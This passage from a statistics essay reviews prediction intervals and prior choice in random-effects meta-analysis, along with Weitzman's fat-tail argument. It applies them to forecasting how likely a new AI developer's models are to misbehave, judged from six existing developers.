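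One paper applied several methods to 14 studies of how easily people with eating disorders switch between tasks, compared with healthy controls. A uniform prior on τ gave a prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84 for a new study. An inverse-gamma prior gave −0.008 to 0.73, which is 23% narrower, and a third prior gave nearly the same result. According to the paper, this didn't materially change the conclusions, but the difference is noticeable for a data set with more than twice as many groups as there are developers in the example.

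Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested the standard 95% prediction interval with REML estimates on 10,000 simulated meta-analyses per setting. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the true effect in a new study when all studies were about equally precise.

| τ² divided by each study's noise variance | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
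| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% |

For developers with four models each, the ratio in the first column is 4 if τ equals σ, and 1 if τ is half of σ. In the second case, six developers would fall between the first two columns, with coverage of about 90%.

Coverage in the middle rows falls as studies are added, probably because the t multiplier drops quickly, from 3.2 with five studies to 2.3 with ten, while estimates of τ² are still poor and often zero. The good coverage with five studies is therefore partly luck, since the large multiplier makes up for a bad estimate of τ².

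Corrections designed for the mean can also fail when used for prediction intervals. Partlett and Riley applied several methods to baseline blood pressure differences in seven trials. Most gave a prediction interval of about −0.9 to 1.0, but the version based on Kenward–Roger gave −41 to 41 because its formula produced very few degrees of freedom.

Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, draw many values of τ² instead of relying on a single estimate, and simulate a new study for each value. They draw these values from a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence intervals for τ² at every confidence level into one distribution. In simulations, their prediction intervals had coverage close to 95%.

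*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) refines this approach. For each draw of τ², the new method draws a mean, and then a new study from that mean and variance. In the paper's simulations, the standard intervals did worst with five studies. The new method's intervals were slightly wider than its predecessor's, and their coverage was at least as high. The simulated studies differ greatly in precision, which may be why the results for five studies are worse than those in the table above. Partlett and Riley also found lower coverage, 87%, when one of five studies was much larger than the rest and τ² equalled the noise variance of the others.

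One of Noma and Schwarzer's examples shows the difference. It combines six comparisons of a blood thinner with placebo or no treatment for preventing strokes, and the estimate of τ² is zero. The standard prediction interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.24 to 0.59. Theirs runs from 0.20 to 0.77, which is about 50% wider on the log scale. Both intervals are below 1, which suggests that the drug would also work in a new trial.

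Methods based on confidence distributions need no prior, which may appeal to an evaluator who doesn't want to defend one. But in the noise-free case, the confidence distribution for τ is identical to the posterior under a flat prior on log τ, so both give the same predicted risks for the seventh developer. Anyone who thinks that prior puts too much weight on large values of τ has the same reason to distrust the upper tail of the confidence distribution.

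*Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues, 2019) tested eleven vague priors and found that none gave prediction intervals with accurate coverage when there were fewer than ten studies. With seven studies, the uniform prior on τ gave intervals that were too wide, and several others gave intervals that were too narrow once the studies differed appreciably. Two inverse-gamma priors that differed only in their parameters, 0.001 and 0.01, performed quite differently. The choice of prior also changed the conclusion of a real meta-analysis of 22 trials of antidepressants for chronic pain, where the prediction interval included zero under six of the priors and excluded it under five.

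Whether this counts against Bayesian forecasts depends on what kind of coverage the evaluator wants. Hamaguchi and colleagues measure coverage at fixed values of τ. Röver and colleagues point out that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, so it may contain the truth too often when τ is small and not often enough when τ is large. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the forecast interval for a seventh developer would be too narrow if the true τ were 1.5, but an evaluator who considers that value very unlikely can accept this.

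Individual intervals can also differ widely in coverage even when their average coverage is good. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of the true effects each simulated interval covered. With five studies that differed considerably, about 60% of the intervals from Nagashima and colleagues' method covered more than 99% of the true effects. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to about 95%.

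The same pattern appears in the exact case with six developers. About 44% of the intervals from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom would cover more than 99% of the population of developers, and about 6% would cover less than 80% of it. An evaluator has only one interval and can't tell which kind it is. If a regulator uses that interval for five new companies, either all five forecasts are too wide or all five are too narrow.

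### Expected loss when the spread is unknown

Some decisions depend on the expected loss, which weights each outcome by how bad it is. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that an unknown spread can make this average depend almost entirely on the extreme tail. The argument has four steps:

1. The growth of consumption between now and the distant future, Y, follows a distribution with an unknown standard deviation s, which people have to infer from n observations.
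2. The prior density for s is proportional to s^(−k). A larger k leaves less probability for large values.
3. If Y is normal for any given s, its predictive distribution is a Student-t. Far from the centre, its density falls as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k.
4. An extra unit of future consumption is worth exp(−ηY) to people with risk aversion η. As Y falls, this value grows exponentially, faster than any power can shrink, so its expectation is infinite.

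More data raises the exponent, but the expectation remains infinite for any finite n. Knowing s exactly would make it finite, because a normal density falls faster than exp(−ηY) grows. So even a very large data set gives a completely different answer from knowing s, although the two predictive distributions look almost the same near the centre.

The odds of misbehavior show the same effect. In the six-developer example, the seventh developer's expected odds for a given τ are exp(−4 + 7τ²/12). Under the half-Cauchy prior, the posterior density falls only as a power of τ, so the expected odds averaged over τ are infinite. They are also infinite under the half-normal prior with scale 1, which most analysts would call thin-tailed, because its density falls as exp(−τ²/2), more slowly than exp(7τ²/12) grows. They are finite if the half-normal scale is below about 0.93, and are 0.027 at a scale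 of 0.5.

If an analyst averaged simulated odds under either of the first two priors, the average would be finite but would jump with each new extreme draw.

One reply to Weitzman is that real losses have an upper limit. This reply works well for rates of misbehavior, which can't exceed 100%. A rate of 99.999% has 100 times the odds of a rate of 99.9% but does hardly any more harm. The expected rate is always finite, and in the table it ranges only from 2.5% to 3.8%. If harm is proportional to the rate, the choice of prior matters much less than the chances of exceeding 50% suggest.

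Weitzman accepts that an upper limit makes the expectation finite, and adds one, similar to the monetary value economists put on a human life but for civilization as a whole. This limit is presumably very large, so the expectation depends on its size. The same can happen with developers. Suppose a developer with a rate between 10% and 50% causes a loss of 1 and one above 50% causes a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 with the plug-in estimate, 0.14 and 1.3 under the half-normal priors with scales 0.5 and 1, and 7.2 under the uniform prior. All are finite, but the highest is over 300 times the lowest.

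Critics have also objected that the result depends on strong risk aversion as well as a fat tail, and that it disappears under other assumptions about how people value very low consumption. A related objection is that a prior density proportional to s^(−k) treats all units of measurement alike, which is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the scale, but evaluators who work in logits know something about it and can justify a prior that falls faster. Weitzman answers a similar point about climate by arguing that even with a firm physical limit on warming, the damage from extreme warming would still be very uncertain. For AI developers, the corresponding uncertainty is how much harm a given rate of misbehavior would cause once people rely heavily on the models.

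### Reassurance and alarm

The choice of prior affects how strongly the good records of a few existing labs suggest that a new one will be safe. Suppose the six developers have the same mean as before but an observed spread of only 0.3 logits, so they all look safe and much alike. The plug-in estimate gives a seventh developer a one in 75 million chance of exceeding 10%. The chance is about one in 780 under a flat prior on log τ, and one in 260 under a flat prior on τ. These risks are still small, but the plug-in estimate treats τ as known exactly. Six developers are too few to justify that, so the estimate is a poor basis for a safety exemption for new entrants.

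Alarming figures are just as sensitive to the prior. Under the uniform prior, a new developer has a 0.72% chance of exceeding 50%, but most of that comes from values of τ above 2. Cutting the prior off at 2 reduces it to 0.22%, while the chance of exceeding 10% only falls from 6.8% to 5.5%. Someone could apply the 0.72% to a few dozen future companies and warn that one of them will quite possibly misbehave most of the time, but none of the six developers does so, and someone who starts with a narrower prior has no reason to accept the warning.

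Medical experience gives some guidance, though not decisive, on which values of τ are too large. Röver cites a classification for log odds ratios in which a τ between 0.5 and 1 is "fairly high" and anything above 1 is "fairly extreme". In the six-developer example, almost half the posterior probability under the uniform prior is above 1. Raw rates probably vary more than treatment effects, so an evaluator could reasonably allow a τ of 1.5, but would need a specific argument for 3.

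All these forecasts also assume that the seventh developer comes from the same population as the first six. Higgins and colleagues set the same condition for a new study, which must be similar enough to have qualified for the original analysis. A company founded by former staff of the existing labs might meet this condition, but one that fine-tunes another firm's model and has no safety team might not. In that case, even a perfect estimate of τ would be the wrong basis for forecasting the company's risk.

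The estimate is still useful for a moderate threshold such as 10%, because every prior in the original table gives a chance between 2% and 7%. Many decisions, such as whether to test a new company's first model before release, would be the same at either end of that range. For the 50% threshold, it would be more honest to publish the prior next to the result and explain that the prior mostly determines it.
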